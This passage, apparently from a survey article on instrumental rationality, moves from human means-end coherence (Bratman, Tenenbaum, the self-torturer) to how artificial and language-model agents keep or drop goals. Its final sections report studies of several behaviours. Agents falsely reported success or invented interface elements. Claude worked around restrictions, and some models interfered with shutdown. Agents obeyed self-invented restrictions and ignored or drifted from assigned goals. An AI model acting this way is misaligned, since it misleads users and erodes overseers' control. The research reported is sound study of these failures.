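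But the waste is often trivial, and the irrationality can still be glaring. The waste may even bring a benefit, as when the swimmer gets fit by training hard for a race she will never enter. The costs also seem to come from having the intention, not from the race, and Way holds that the benefits of having an attitude transmit to what is necessary for those benefits. If so, a ruler who cannot stop intending to rule could save himself some wasted attention by intending the murder. Nobody would act on so small a reason to intend it, but Way meant his account of unalterable ends to avoid giving the ruler any such reason.

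In a 2021 book, Worsnip instead thinks that coherence provides reasons about how to deliberate, in particular reasons to treat incoherent combinations as off-limits. When the swimmer is deciding what to do, she should consider racing and registering, or doing neither, but should not consider going on planning to race without registering. Her other reasons then determine which of the remaining options she should take.

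This division is attractive because it gives coherence a role without making it a reason for the race or the murder. It also fits the case of John and his milk, since he can leave the incoherent option off his list without thinking about coherence. Worsnip has less to say to someone who asks why the option should be off the list, because he holds that deliberating in this way is simply fitting and that no further benefit explains why. Anyone threatened by Way's demon, who kills people for being coherent, would also surely want to consider the option that Worsnip excludes.

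Worsnip has separately proposed that what makes attitudes incoherent is that they are hard to keep in full awareness. Suppose the swimmer consciously considers that she will race only if she now intends to register, and that she does not intend to, but is not disposed to change any of these attitudes. Then it is doubtful that she still intends to race. This is close to Finlay's claim that nobody knowingly refuses the means while keeping the end, but it allows for someone who avoids facing the facts, as the swimmer may be doing when she keeps closing the registration page. The proposal has more trouble with people who knowingly act against their own judgement, if there are such people, because their attitudes are supposed to be incoherent too.

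Brunero's 2020 book explains the fault by what counts as success for each attitude. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the person carries it out. Because the swimmer does not intend to register, her intention to race and her belief that she will race only if she intends to register cannot both succeed. If the belief is true, she will not race, and if she does race, the belief is false.

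According to Byeong D. Lee (2025), Brunero takes the "aim" of an attitude to be its "job description", its role in a person's psychology, which has nothing to do with reasons. Brunero also borrows from Bratman the idea that intentions aim at controlled action. He can therefore say what is wrong with the swimmer without showing that she has a reason to be coherent. Lee disagrees with him and argues that rational requirements are normative.

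Brunero's explanation also distinguishes between the three ways out. If the swimmer registers, her intention to race can succeed, and if she gives up the race, she has no intention left that could fail. But if she talks herself out of a true belief about the entry rules, her intention will still fail, although her attitudes no longer guarantee that it will. This is a better reason to rank that way out last than the feeling that it is cheating.

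Having attitudes that cannot all succeed is not always irrational, though. An author may believe every claim in her book and still write in the preface that it is bound to contain some errors. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but many philosophers think she is perfectly rational. One could answer that she has hundreds of beliefs and cannot tell which is false, whereas the swimmer has one end and knows exactly what will defeat it. That difference seems real, but it concerns what each woman can do about the failure, not whether her attitudes can all succeed. Reasons-first accounts handle the author's case more easily, since she may have good evidence both for each claim in the book and for the one in the preface.

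### Pressure instead of requirements

If attitudes exert more or less pressure on one another, as Fogal proposes, it should be possible to rank the ways out in each case. If the swimmer has planned her whole year around the race, registering is probably more rational. If she decided to race on a whim and thinks she should rest her shoulder, giving up the race may be more rational. This view fits the advice people usually give their friends better than a rule that treats all ways out alike.

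The shopper and his beans are a problem for Fogal's view too. Suppose that the pressures on him to put down his basket exactly balance the pressures not to, and that there is no pressure on him to change his mind about the left-hand can. Each of his attitudes then seems acceptable, including his lack of an intention to put the basket down. If he is still irrational, there must be some pressure against the combination as a whole, and Fogal would have to explain where it comes from. A strict requirement against the combination does not have this problem.

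Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *Coherence as Competence*, doubts that there is one thing here to explain. She argues that the notion of coherence behind these requirements is slippery, and that our judgments of blatant irrationality match the standard list of requirements only imperfectly. She holds that incoherent people typically show bad dispositions, which conflict with competence at following the norms for belief and action. Her view is close to Raz's, and it allows that there may sometimes be nothing wrong with an incoherent person. "Is Incoherence Always Incoherent?" (Claire Field, 2025) takes up a related question.

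Lisa Bastian has proposed a more lenient duty, an "imperfect duty to be coherent". "Imperfect" is the Kantian term for duties that leave some latitude, such as the duty to help others. If the duty to be coherent is like that, the swimmer might be allowed to intend to swim one race while refusing to register for it, but she could hardly do so every season.

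## Giving up an end over time

Suppose the swimmer decides every month to enter a race, then gives up the plan on the evening registration closes because she finds the form tedious. She is never incoherent for long, since giving up the end satisfies the wide-scope requirement each time. After a year she has trained hard and paid a coach but has not swum in any races.

A rule that she can satisfy in this way seems too lenient. To fix this, Michael Bratman adds a requirement that intentions be fairly stable. Sergio Tenenbaum thinks philosophers go wrong earlier, when they base their theories on a person's attitudes at a moment instead of on what she is doing over months or years.

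### Plans that resist reconsideration

Bratman set out his planning theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People need to make some decisions in advance because deliberation takes time and they have to coordinate what they do today with what they and others will do next week. Once the swimmer has decided on the June race, she can book a train and ask a clubmate to share a room. None of this works if she reopens the question every morning, so her intentions should resist reconsideration to some degree. In *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman still lists stability over time among the norms of rational intention, along with consistency and means-end coherence.

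As with coherent habits, though, even if the swimmer has reason to be generally slow to reconsider, it does not follow that she goes wrong on an evening when reconsidering does her no harm. Bratman later objected to "brute shuffling", a kind of change that can look faulty even then. A person does this when she abandons one commitment for an incompatible one that she regards as equal to it or impossible to compare with it.

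Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French. The young man cannot compare the two options. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight. Each decision fits something he values, so he is governing himself both times. But Bratman thinks he governs himself less over time than if he had kept to his first choice. Changes within a larger plan matter less. A law student who moves from criminal law to tort law is still earning her degree, and if she has learned something that decisively favours the move, it would be stubborn not to make it.

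To explain why it matters whether a person's decisions connect in this way, Bratman compares carrying out a plan to acting with other people. When two people share a plan, each intends that they succeed partly through the other's intention, and each tries to fit the details of her part to the other's. Someone who follows a strategy she chose before an interview stands in a similar relation to her earlier self. The comparison is inexact, because what she does at the interview cannot affect what she decided beforehand. Bratman finds a closer match in the generations of builders who work on one cathedral.

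Temptation is a problem for this account. Suppose you resolve in the morning to have only one drink at tonight's party, but you know that at the party you will think it better to have more, and that you will later regret having more. If you stick to one drink, you act against your judgement at the time, and if you have more, you abandon your plan. Neither looks like self-government, although willpower is supposed to be a prime example of it.

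Bratman's solution is that people who govern themselves over time also treat doing so as one of their ends. If you care enough about this end, it can change what you favour at the party, so that you keep your resolution without acting against your own judgement. Bratman rejects the simpler idea that the end is just to be steadfast, because that would only be a concern for mental tidiness. He also accepts that other ends can outweigh self-governance.

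This gives the monthly swimmer something to lose if she wants to govern her own life over time. She may not want to, or she may drop this end too when it becomes tiresome. Bratman says this end is plausibly worth wanting, and it probably is, but that is advice about which ends to have. The complaint against her was supposed to hold whatever her ends are.

### Ends that take months or years

In *Rational Powers in Action II*, a blog post on his 2020 book, Tenenbaum writes that instrumental reasoning always connects one thing a person is doing to another thing she is doing. For example, she is making batter for the sake of making a cake. Both activities take time, unlike a preference or choice she has at an instant. In *Minimalism about Intention*, he likewise argues that intentions should have a much more modest role in the theory of practical rationality, and that actions should have the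 main one.

Making the cake partly determines what she does even when she is not working on it. If a friend rings and asks for help moving house, she says she can't because she is baking.

This gives Tenenbaum a further answer to Brunero's objection about the swimmer who never starts preparing. In his replies to a symposium on the book in Philosophical Inquiries (2023), Tenenbaum says that if she turns down a party because of the race, she has already taken a means to swimming it. This answer makes Brunero's counterexample rarer but doesn't remove it, since a swimmer's decision might make no difference to anything she does. Tenenbaum is somewhat inclined to call even that swimmer incoherent, but suggests that the conflict may be in her beliefs.

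Most ends are also vague. The baker has not settled exactly how good the cake must be or when it must be ready. She has whipped the eggs and is listening to the radio. There seems to be no exact moment when it becomes too late to make a decent cake, so at every moment she can prefer to listen a little longer. If she always acts on that preference, she will never make the cake.

Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, quotes the conditions under which Tenenbaum thinks a writer can fail in the same way. In outline, they are:

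1. Finishing the book takes many separate pieces of work.
2. She could have skipped any one of them and still finished.
3. Often she would rather do something else, since one piece of work is so unlikely to matter.
4. If she skipped the work every time she felt like that, there would be no book.
5. Whenever she could work, she prefers working to never writing the book at all.

Someone who skips the work her end requires every time has plainly failed at something she was trying to do, but it is hard to say which idle hour was the mistake. Tenenbaum suggests that perhaps none was. On his account, the principle of instrumental reasoning permits her to work when she would prefer not to, and requires her to do so on some of these occasions, but not on any particular one. He concludes that whether a person is rational over a period does not depend only on whether she is rational at each moment.

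The usual definition of means-end incoherence does not cover this writer, because she never believes, at any particular hour, that she must work *now*. Unlike the monthly swimmer, she has never given up her end.

### A thousand steps towards agony

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, devised a case with the same structure and definite steps. A man agrees to wear a medical device that applies electric current to his body. As White (2017) quotes the description, the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increments are too small to feel. In Tenenbaum's version, the man receives $100,000 for each step up and can never go back down. Stopping at setting 20 would bring him $2 million. Setting 1,000 would bring him $100 million, but he would be in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to have the device removed.

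With "≻" for "he would rather stop at the first setting than at the second", his preferences are:

1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1, 3 ≻ 2, …, 1,000 ≻ 999

0 ≻ 1,000

The preferences in the upper line make sense, since each step causes him little or no noticeable pain and earns him $100,000. The preference in the lower line makes sense too. But together they form a cycle. Wherever he stops, he would rather have stopped at some other setting, so he cannot pick the one he most prefers. And if he follows his preference each time he can move up, he ends up at 1,000.

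Decision theory, in its standard form, tells people to choose whatever maximizes their expected utility, a measure based on their preferences. According to Tenenbaum, it has to say that there is a last setting at which the man may stop, and that stopping any later is irrational. In a chapter based on work with Diana Raffman, he argues that this cannot be right. Suppose the last permissible setting is 400. A woman with a bad back is already in exactly as much pain as setting 400 would cause. Someone offers her $100,000 to test a cosmetic product that will raise her pain to the level of setting 401. She cannot feel the difference, and she would like a new kitchen. It would be absurd to call her irrational for accepting. (The comparison has to give her the same wealth as the self-torturer, since a man who has already earned $40 million may not care about another $100,000.)

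If the woman may accept, the difference between 400 and 401 cannot by itself make the man's next step wrong. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum explains that the man's whole series of choices, unlike the woman's single choice, bears on his end of living relatively free of pain. The man may therefore refuse a step he would prefer to take, and he must refuse some step before the pain becomes unacceptable, though it need not be any particular one.

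A man who drifts up to 1,000 never decides to give up a life without much pain; he loses it while still pursuing it. He could have revised his ends sensibly at the start, like someone Tenenbaum imagines in his reply to Andreou. She at first wants as much money as possible and no pain at all. When she hears the offer, she settles for a significant amount of money and no more than a little pain, and she stops at a setting that gives her both.

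### How much is enough

Andreou accepts much of this theory but thinks "acceptable" cannot just mean "good enough". Suppose the self-torturer finds stopping at 0 satisfactory but would find stopping at 20 great. Stopping at 0 then seems irrational. Andreou proposes that when there is no most preferred option, a person should choose one from the highest category available to her, whether that is "great" or merely "bad".

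Tenenbaum agrees that such categories exist within a single end. A dinner at a famous restaurant in Copenhagen may be superb, and one at his local taqueria pretty good. If he cannot afford Copenhagen as well as a new car and a comfortable retirement, he can revise his end from a superb meal to an excellent one nearby. But he doubts that anything makes a *combination* of money and pain "great" apart from how well it meets each end. People do seem to judge whole bargains this way, but Andreou would still have to explain what makes such a judgement correct for a particular person when her ends conflict.

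Andreou also doubts that the idle writer is blameless at every moment. What she completes in an hour may be harmless, but during that hour she may also be frittering away her life. This can be true now even if a brush with death transforms her next week. Tenenbaum replies that frittering away one's life is unlike crossing a street, which one can be doing without ever reaching the other side. If she reforms in time, he says, she was not frittering her life away, so nobody can hold her to account for it now.

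That conflicts with how people talk, since it is natural to say that a man was frittering away his life until he met his wife. But Andreou's point is a limited objection. She agrees that the larger activity makes the writer irrational at a given moment, and not the other way round, so the fault still cannot be found by looking at that moment alone.

Tenenbaum and Andreou disagree more sharply about Larry, who cannot compare being a professional footballer with being a stay-at-home father. He decides on football and buys a ball and net for $200. Ten minutes later he changes his mind, and now he needs a $200 instructional DVD for fathers. Tenenbaum does not think this is irrational unless Larry does it so often that he no longer has enough money. Andreou thinks even doing it once is a mistake, because he could have had the same life and kept the $200. She seems right if nothing happened in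 those ten minutes. But if Larry spent them finding out how much his children would miss him, his change of mind was reasonable even though it cost him $200.

### Means that actually suffice

Fix argues in *The Instrumental Rule* (2020) that the rule about means and ends requires people to take means that actually suffice for their ends. He thinks nearly everyone has misread it as requiring people to intend the means they believe necessary. He claims that his interpretation explains everything the usual one can, as well as some standards of correctness for the will that the usual one doesn't.

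Fix's version handles the writer's case better. No single hour of work is necessary for her book, so the usual rule never requires her to write today. Even if working *enough* hours is necessary, she could satisfy the usual rule by sincerely intending all year to work them, without ever doing so. She would not satisfy Fix's rule, which requires her to take sufficient means.

The claim that the person's beliefs do not matter is harder to accept. Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, discusses a thirsty man who drinks petrol because he thinks it is water. Petrol will not quench his thirst, so he has not taken sufficient means, but his reasoning seems faultless. Tenenbaum prefers to state his principle in terms of what people know, though he says that anyone attached to the opposite intuition can "change a couple of words in the principle". Perhaps we should say that the man fails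 at his end without being irrational. If so, Fix's rule is a good account of success in pursuing an end but a poor guide to when we may criticize someone's reasoning.

Brunero objects to the move from necessary to sufficient means. Tenenbaum holds that a person is irrational if she knowingly fails to pursue some sufficient means to her end. In Brunero's example, Patty, who chairs a philosophy department, is trying to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the Dean would work, but refuses to do it on principle. Instead she lobbies the hiring committee and writes a detailed request, unsure whether this will be enough. Blackmail is the only means she knows to be sufficient, so Tenenbaum's view seems to imply that she is irrational, although she has done nothing irrational.

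Tenenbaum answers that Patty's end is really *trying* to get a hire, and lobbying is sufficient for that. If a leader ordered him to get a hire and he explained that he might not be able to, a reasonable leader would tell him to try his best. Brunero objects that this excuses too many people. He imagines another Patty, who could get her hire by walking over to Mathematics Hall to collect some paperwork, but has a phobia of the building and lobbies the committee instead. She too can say that she is only trying. Tenenbaum replies that if the phobia makes the visit so unpleasant that she adopts the end of staying away, he does not think any theory of instrumental rationality should rule out her choice. He admits that he is not sure what his theory should say if she stays away against her own judgement.

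Paul doubts that trying has a lower standard of its own. A runner who is really trying to finish tomorrow's marathon will not stay out all night, even though she could do that and still *try* to finish. She judges her plans by whether they would let her finish. Paul seems right, which suggests that going from "get a hire" to "try to get a hire" can be a quiet way of giving up part of an end. The principled Patty does not need to make that change, because she would still count only a hire as success.

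### A change of mind or a failure

Tenenbaum says that a person can abandon an end without being instrumentally irrational, unless it serves another end that she keeps. He adds that abandoning it may still be irrational on other grounds, for instance because the end was worth pursuing.

Paul thinks this is too permissive. One of her examples, taken from Tenenbaum's own book, is a coward who knows himself well and always adjusts his ends in time, so that he never has an end while shrinking from the means. Tenenbaum holds that the coward has an instrumental vice but never acts irrationally. He compares the vice to his own odd way of holding a pen, which smudges the ink of fountain pens but does no harm with other pens. Paul replies that putting some ends out of one's own reach can be an advantage, as it is for people who resist temptation. To explain why the coward's limits are bad and theirs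 are good, Tenenbaum would need a view about which ends are worth having, and he does not want a theory of instrumental rationality to include one. Paul takes this as a motive for norms of persistence like Bratman's. She also suggests that treating every lapse as a problem may be the best way to keep lapses few, even if such a rule is stricter than anyone could justify.

Tenenbaum can accept the last point. For people who want to finish *War and Peace* on holiday and know they will otherwise procrastinate, he recommends policies such as reading ten pages before breakfast. Such a policy helps the writer but doesn't address the coward's case, because nobody adopts one for an end she has already dropped.

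Another of Tenenbaum's examples shows why the coward's habit is suspicious. A man who has always wanted to skydive stands at the open door of the plane. He has to jump soon enough, but no rule can determine the exact second. If he had given up the idea at home because he predicted that he would never jump, he would have treated his own cowardice as something outside his control, like the weather. Tenenbaum finds something objectionable in that, but he also thinks that a man who ignores his limitations is not facing reality. He leaves the matter open. The answer presumably depends in part on whether the man has ever tried to jump.

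If an end guides what people do even when they aren't working toward it, what they do at those times can show whether they have given it up. Suppose the writer hasn't worked on her book for months. If she accepts a summer abroad without considering the book, she has changed her mind, even if she has told no one. If she turns the trip down because of the book and then spends the summer online, she still has the end, and once it is too late to write an acceptable book, she has failed to achieve it. She cannot turn that failure into a change of mind by announcing in September that she never cared much about the book. Some cases will be unclear, because there is no exact moment when it becomes too late. And as Matthias Haase points out in the same issue of Philosophical Inquiries, people sometimes work on a paper because they enjoy it or learn from it, in which case they need not be aiming to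 finish in time.

By this test, the monthly swimmer changes her mind twelve times but fails at none of the twelve races, because she gives up each one while she could still have entered. If she also wants to be a competitive swimmer, she has failed at that all year, even though there may have been no single evening on which she had to register. If she wants only to train and have things to look forward to, she has had what she wanted, and it is hard to find any instrumental fault in her.

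## How artificial agents are built to keep or drop goals, since 1990

The swimmer who drops a race every month decides for herself when to give one up. Someone who builds an artificial agent has to decide in advance, at least in outline, when the agent will give up what it is pursuing. Around 1990, several computer scientists drew on Bratman's planning theory to write rules for this. They called what the agent pursues its goal, and their rules allowed it fewer grounds for dropping a goal than the swimmer has. Many of today's agents run on language models, for which nobody writes such rules, so researchers have to find out by experiment when these agents keep a goal and when they drop it.

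### Goals that persist

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), tried to state exactly when an agent can drop its goals. They offered their principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. Their main device is the persistent goal. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

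1. it has chosen that *p* will come true later;
2. it believes that *p* is not true yet; and
3. before it stops choosing *p*, it will believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

A swimmer built to this definition could drop the goal of swimming a race once she had swum it or learned that the club had cancelled it. A doubled fee or a sore shoulder would not allow her to drop it. A person can give up an end simply by deciding to, but this agent must first change its beliefs.

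Because the third condition uses the word "never" rather than "impossible", it allows the agent to drop a goal that it could still achieve. Suppose the agent predicts that it will never register, and knows that nobody can race without registering. It can infer that it will never race, and the definition then allows it to drop the goal. Tenenbaum's skydiver would do much the same if he stayed at home because he predicted that he would not jump.

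Cohen and Levesque also allow for commitments that depend on a further condition. An agent racing only to qualify for a championship could drop the race on learning that there will be no championship. This lets an agent give up some goals it would otherwise have to keep, but only under conditions built into the commitment.

The definition also doesn't require an agent to take the means to its goal. In 1992 Munindar Singh pointed out an absurd result. An agent might have a persistent goal that something improbable will happen, never be wrong when it believes the thing has happened, and never conclude that it is impossible. Since the theory assumes that no agent keeps a goal for ever, it follows that the improbable thing will happen, even if the agent does nothing about it. To repair this, Creel and colleagues add the requirement to take the means as a separate assumption, that agents do not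 procrastinate for ever. An agent that keeps such a goal, and does not come to think it out of reach, must eventually form a plan that it believes it is carrying out.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat beliefs, goals and intentions as separate attitudes (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). Goals are desires the agent has chosen, finds consistent with one another and believes it can achieve. Intentions are the goals it has committed to pursuing. Their framework allows several rules for when a commitment ends.

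| Commitment | The agent keeps an intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

Only the open-minded agent can give up a goal as the swimmer does when she decides that a race is not worth the trouble. The rule permits this but does not specify when an agent should do so.

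Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent, open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It may change its ends, but it will not reconsider a chosen means while it believes that means is available. If such an agent has decided to go to the race by train and learns that the train is slow, it can take the train or give up the race, but it will not consider the bus. This comes close to Hill's command to take the necessary means or give up the end, except that the means the agent has chosen need not be necessary.

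Rao and Georgeff assumed that every intention eventually ends. A blind agent can drop an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it will always come to believe it has succeeded. To prove that it actually succeeds, they had to add the assumption that its beliefs are true. They were not very satisfied with these theorems, because the same conclusions follow whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

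Their logic also lets an agent be in something like the swimmer's condition. An agent can intend one thing, believe that it always brings another, and not intend the other. This is meant to allow for side effects, as when a dentist pulls a tooth without intending the pain. But the same formula covers an agent that intends to race, believes that racing always involves registering, and does not intend to register. The formula does not distinguish a side effect, like the pain, from a means, like registering. A working program would presumably leave the search for means to its planner.

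Later designers gave agents more ways to manage their goals. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*, for example, specifies how an agent can abort or suspend a goal.

### Bold and cautious agents

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that the longer a real agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and undermine the assumptions it started from. They grant that an ideal agent without limits might reconsider everything and work out its best action again at every instant.

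In a 1991 simulation, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how much commitment helps an agent, using a simplified version of the Tileworld testbed. The agent moved around a grid with obstacles. Holes appeared and later disappeared, and the agent won a hole's points by reaching it in time. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before making another, while a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured what share of the available points each agent won.

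The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When it changed fast, the bold agents kept walking towards holes that were no longer there, so the cautious ones did better. Bold agents improved if they reconsidered whenever their target disappeared.

These results support Bratman's view that plans should resist reconsideration to some degree, and suggest that the right degree depends on the surroundings. They are less informative about giving up ends, because an agent that turns from one hole to another has only changed how it pursues a high score, and none of the agents could decide that points were not worth having.

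### Dropping an outcome and keeping the function

Many models of artificial agents make this feature explicit by giving the agent a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) represent an agent's situation as a graph whose variables stand for chance events, the agent's decision and its utility. The agent chooses a policy, or rule for making the decision, that maximizes its expected utility.

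One of their examples is a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that coffee is worth 10 to the robot, beans cost 3 and staying put is worth nothing:

- Beans at 3: 10 − 3 = 7, so the robot fetches the coffee.
- Beans at 12: 10 − 12 = −2, so it stays put.

In the second case the robot has stopped pursuing coffee, and for a better reason than a single-minded agent could have, but its utility function hasn't changed. If the price falls again, the robot will go for coffee, whereas a swimmer who has given up racing may not care that the club has halved the fee.

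The robot chooses its policy but not its utility function, which is part of the problem description. A researcher can replace that function, but nothing the robot does within the model counts as giving it up. Ward and colleagues consider only a single decision. A model with later decisions might let the agent change the function that guides them, but whether it would have any reason to do so is a separate dispute.

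A fixed function is therefore a little like an unalterable end, but it is less confining than the ambition of the ruler who cannot retire. The ruler has one end and one means to it, whereas a maximizer can abandon any particular outcome if the drawbacks of pursuing it are great enough, provided that its function counts them.

The swimmer's incoherence cannot arise in this model. Ward and colleagues define an agent as intending to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, since she would not bother if they were going to grow anyway. By this test, a robot that gets the coffee also intends every necessary step, including buying the beans and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off first. A robot that skips a necessary step has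 not intentionally fetched coffee. Finlay argued for a similar conclusion about people, but here it follows from the definition and the assumption that the agent chooses the best policy.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

Ward and colleagues note that belief-desire-intention models usually treat intention as a basic notion and are hard to combine with statistical learning. They are therefore poorly suited to language-model agents, in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Training gives such an agent some tendencies, and a developer then assigns it a task in the "system prompt", text that comes before the rest of the conversation.

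Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well four models kept to an assigned goal. Each model managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market and was told either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never told it to switch. The drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that the agent put into suitable stocks, relative to an undisturbed run. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2.

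When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. Using a prompt with the stronger wording "your one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes).

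Newer models drifted much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 and the older GPT-4o-mini in the same market. All except GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps before another model took over its portfolio and transcript. Several models that had been steady on their own continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

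In one version of the experiment, agents had to minimize emissions at first and then switch to pursuing profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most of them identified the new goal and spent new money on profitable stocks, but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Like the swimmer, an agent that behaves this way seems to keep its goal but leave out a step, rather than simply abandoning the goal.

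The agent might also miss the step because it lacks a belief. In a related test, Menon and colleagues compared prompts with and without an explicit statement that the budget included stocks the agent already held. GPT-5-mini struggled without the statement but followed the goal consistently with it, so it had probably not understood what the goal required. The other models improved little or not at all, and it remains unclear whether the comparison with the swimmer holds for them.

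In another experiment by Menon and colleagues, persisting with the original goal counted as failure. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers replaced profit with emissions as the goal in its system prompt. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Claude that reasons before answering mostly switched. The researchers could not tell whether the models that kept pursuing profit had missed the change or disregarded it.

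This poses a problem for Natangelo's (2025) argument in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that language models carry no commitments over from one turn to the next and rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt. If only the latest instructions mattered, every model should have switched. The earlier transcript, which the model processes again each time, evidently also influences its behavior. That is compatible with Natangelo's point that nothing persists inside the model between calls, but an agent can behave as if it had a stable goal without storing one there.

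Training also affects which goals an agent keeps. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes agents that had to write software under constraints in their system prompts. They broke a constraint more often when the pressure to do so appealed to a value related to safety, such as security. If the agents were only losing track of their instructions, they would probably drift toward and away from such values about equally. The asymmetry suggests that some goals from training compete with the assigned one. One model, Grok Code Fast 1, departed from the pattern by drifting away from privacy.

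### When the task is blocked

A single-minded agent drops a goal when it no longer believes it can succeed, but *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) reports that language-model agents frequently continued with tasks for which they lacked an essential tool. Continuing until the task failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early, depending on the model.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes what agents do instead of stopping when a task is impossible. Some invented buttons that were not on the screen, filled in the wrong fields, skipped the impossible step or reported success too soon. They had evidence that the task was impossible, and they could have reported the problem or messaged the user. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent may stop when it believes it has succeeded or believes it never will. The agents that reported success gave the first reason for stopping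 when the evidence supported only the second. It is unclear whether a false report of success reflects anything like a belief, so one cannot simply call it wishful thinking.

Sometimes an agent can reach its goal only by a route that somebody has forbidden. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic describes cases in which its model Claude met a restriction and mostly worked around it instead of stopping. An agent in this position is closer to a student who can pass only by cheating than to a swimmer whose race the club has cancelled, because it can still reach the end but ought to give it up, or at least ask.

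Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, explains why training agents to give up more readily would not be enough. An agent that stops at the first setback is useless for a long project, but one that treats a shutdown order or a changed instruction as another setback confuses two kinds of obstacle. In adversarial tests that Chin reviews, some models interfered with a shutdown procedure to keep working. Clear instructions to allow the shutdown reduced this interference but did not always eliminate it.

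Agents can also make the opposite mistake of keeping a goal without taking the necessary means. In *OptionWorld* (2026), agents handled simulated insurance claims, housing problems and other matters that took many days. Their most frequent failures included not following up or trying again, and obeying restrictions they had made up. Reminders could get them to resume an action, but sometimes too late to finish the work.

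*AgentAbstain* (2026) sets out when an agent should hold back. If a user's demands contradict one another, the agent should refuse and explain why. If the user says "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages or deleting them, it should ask which the user means. It is also a mistake, on this account, to refuse whenever an instruction differs from what the agent expected.

The swimmer can't find a way out by asking, because nobody else set her end. Earlier designers built a related way out into the framework behind *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, where an agent adopts a goal when another agent requests it and keeps it unless that agent cancels the request. Cancelling the request is rather like releasing someone from a promise. The extended version also lets the agent drop a goal it believes impossible and perhaps readopt it if that belief proves mistaken.

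### Ends that come from outside

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that an artificial agent's ends always come from outside it. Aristotle held that natural things have a source of change within themselves and that artefacts, as artefacts, do not. An oak grows and reproduces by its own nature. A bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that, though its wood can still burn or rot. Fourie classes AI systems with the bed, because developers and users impose ends on them through design, training and deployment, and keep those ends in place.

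The means then follow from the end by what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams. Likewise, if developers reward a system for long-range planning and then put it where resources are limited, it may need to acquire resources even though nobody asked it to. Fourie concludes that people should manage such instrumental goals and not expect to eliminate them like software bugs.

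Fourie presents hypothetical necessity as a relation that explains why an artefact has certain features, not as a claim about deliberation. Despite the name, it is not a hypothetical imperative. It is closer to Lee's reading of Kant, on which "you have to grind corn to make flour" is not a command to anyone. If the builders decide against the house, the bricks are no longer necessary, but the change of mind is the builders' own.

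For Kant, by contrast, having an end was an act of the agent's own freedom. The contrast depends on whether an agent can adopt or reject an end for reasons, and the fact that an end came from outside does not show that the agent can't. People get many of their ends from parents and employers, and a nurse whose supervisor asks her to sit with a patient can make this her own end or refuse. Fourie's claim that people also *maintain* a system's ends from outside is more relevant, but it needs evidence about what the system does when nobody is maintaining them.

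In the drift experiments, some models picked up goals from GPT-4o-mini's transcript that nobody had assigned. Fourie can explain such cases as accidents in which training, context and surroundings combine in a way no designer foresaw. An agent that loses its goal this way has not decided to give it up, just as Finlay did not decide to give up his childhood resolution about vegetables.

The coding agents are harder to classify. Fourie allows that people impose different ends on a system through training, deployment and individual requests, and that these ends can conflict. When an agent breaks a developer's rule for the sake of security, one imposed end may simply have displaced another. But people also give up one end for the sake of another, and the second end is often a good reason to give up the first. The measurements record only what the agents did, so they cannot show whether an agent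 gave up an end for a reason or one end merely displaced another. Arike and colleagues explicitly make no claim about what happens inside the models.

One of Fourie's practical suggestions is to shorten the period over which a system plans, so that acquiring resources and preserving itself are less likely to be necessary for its task. This would work much like the release Kant describes, except that the developer, rather than the agent, would change the purpose.

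## Whether an artificial agent must preserve its goals, since 2008

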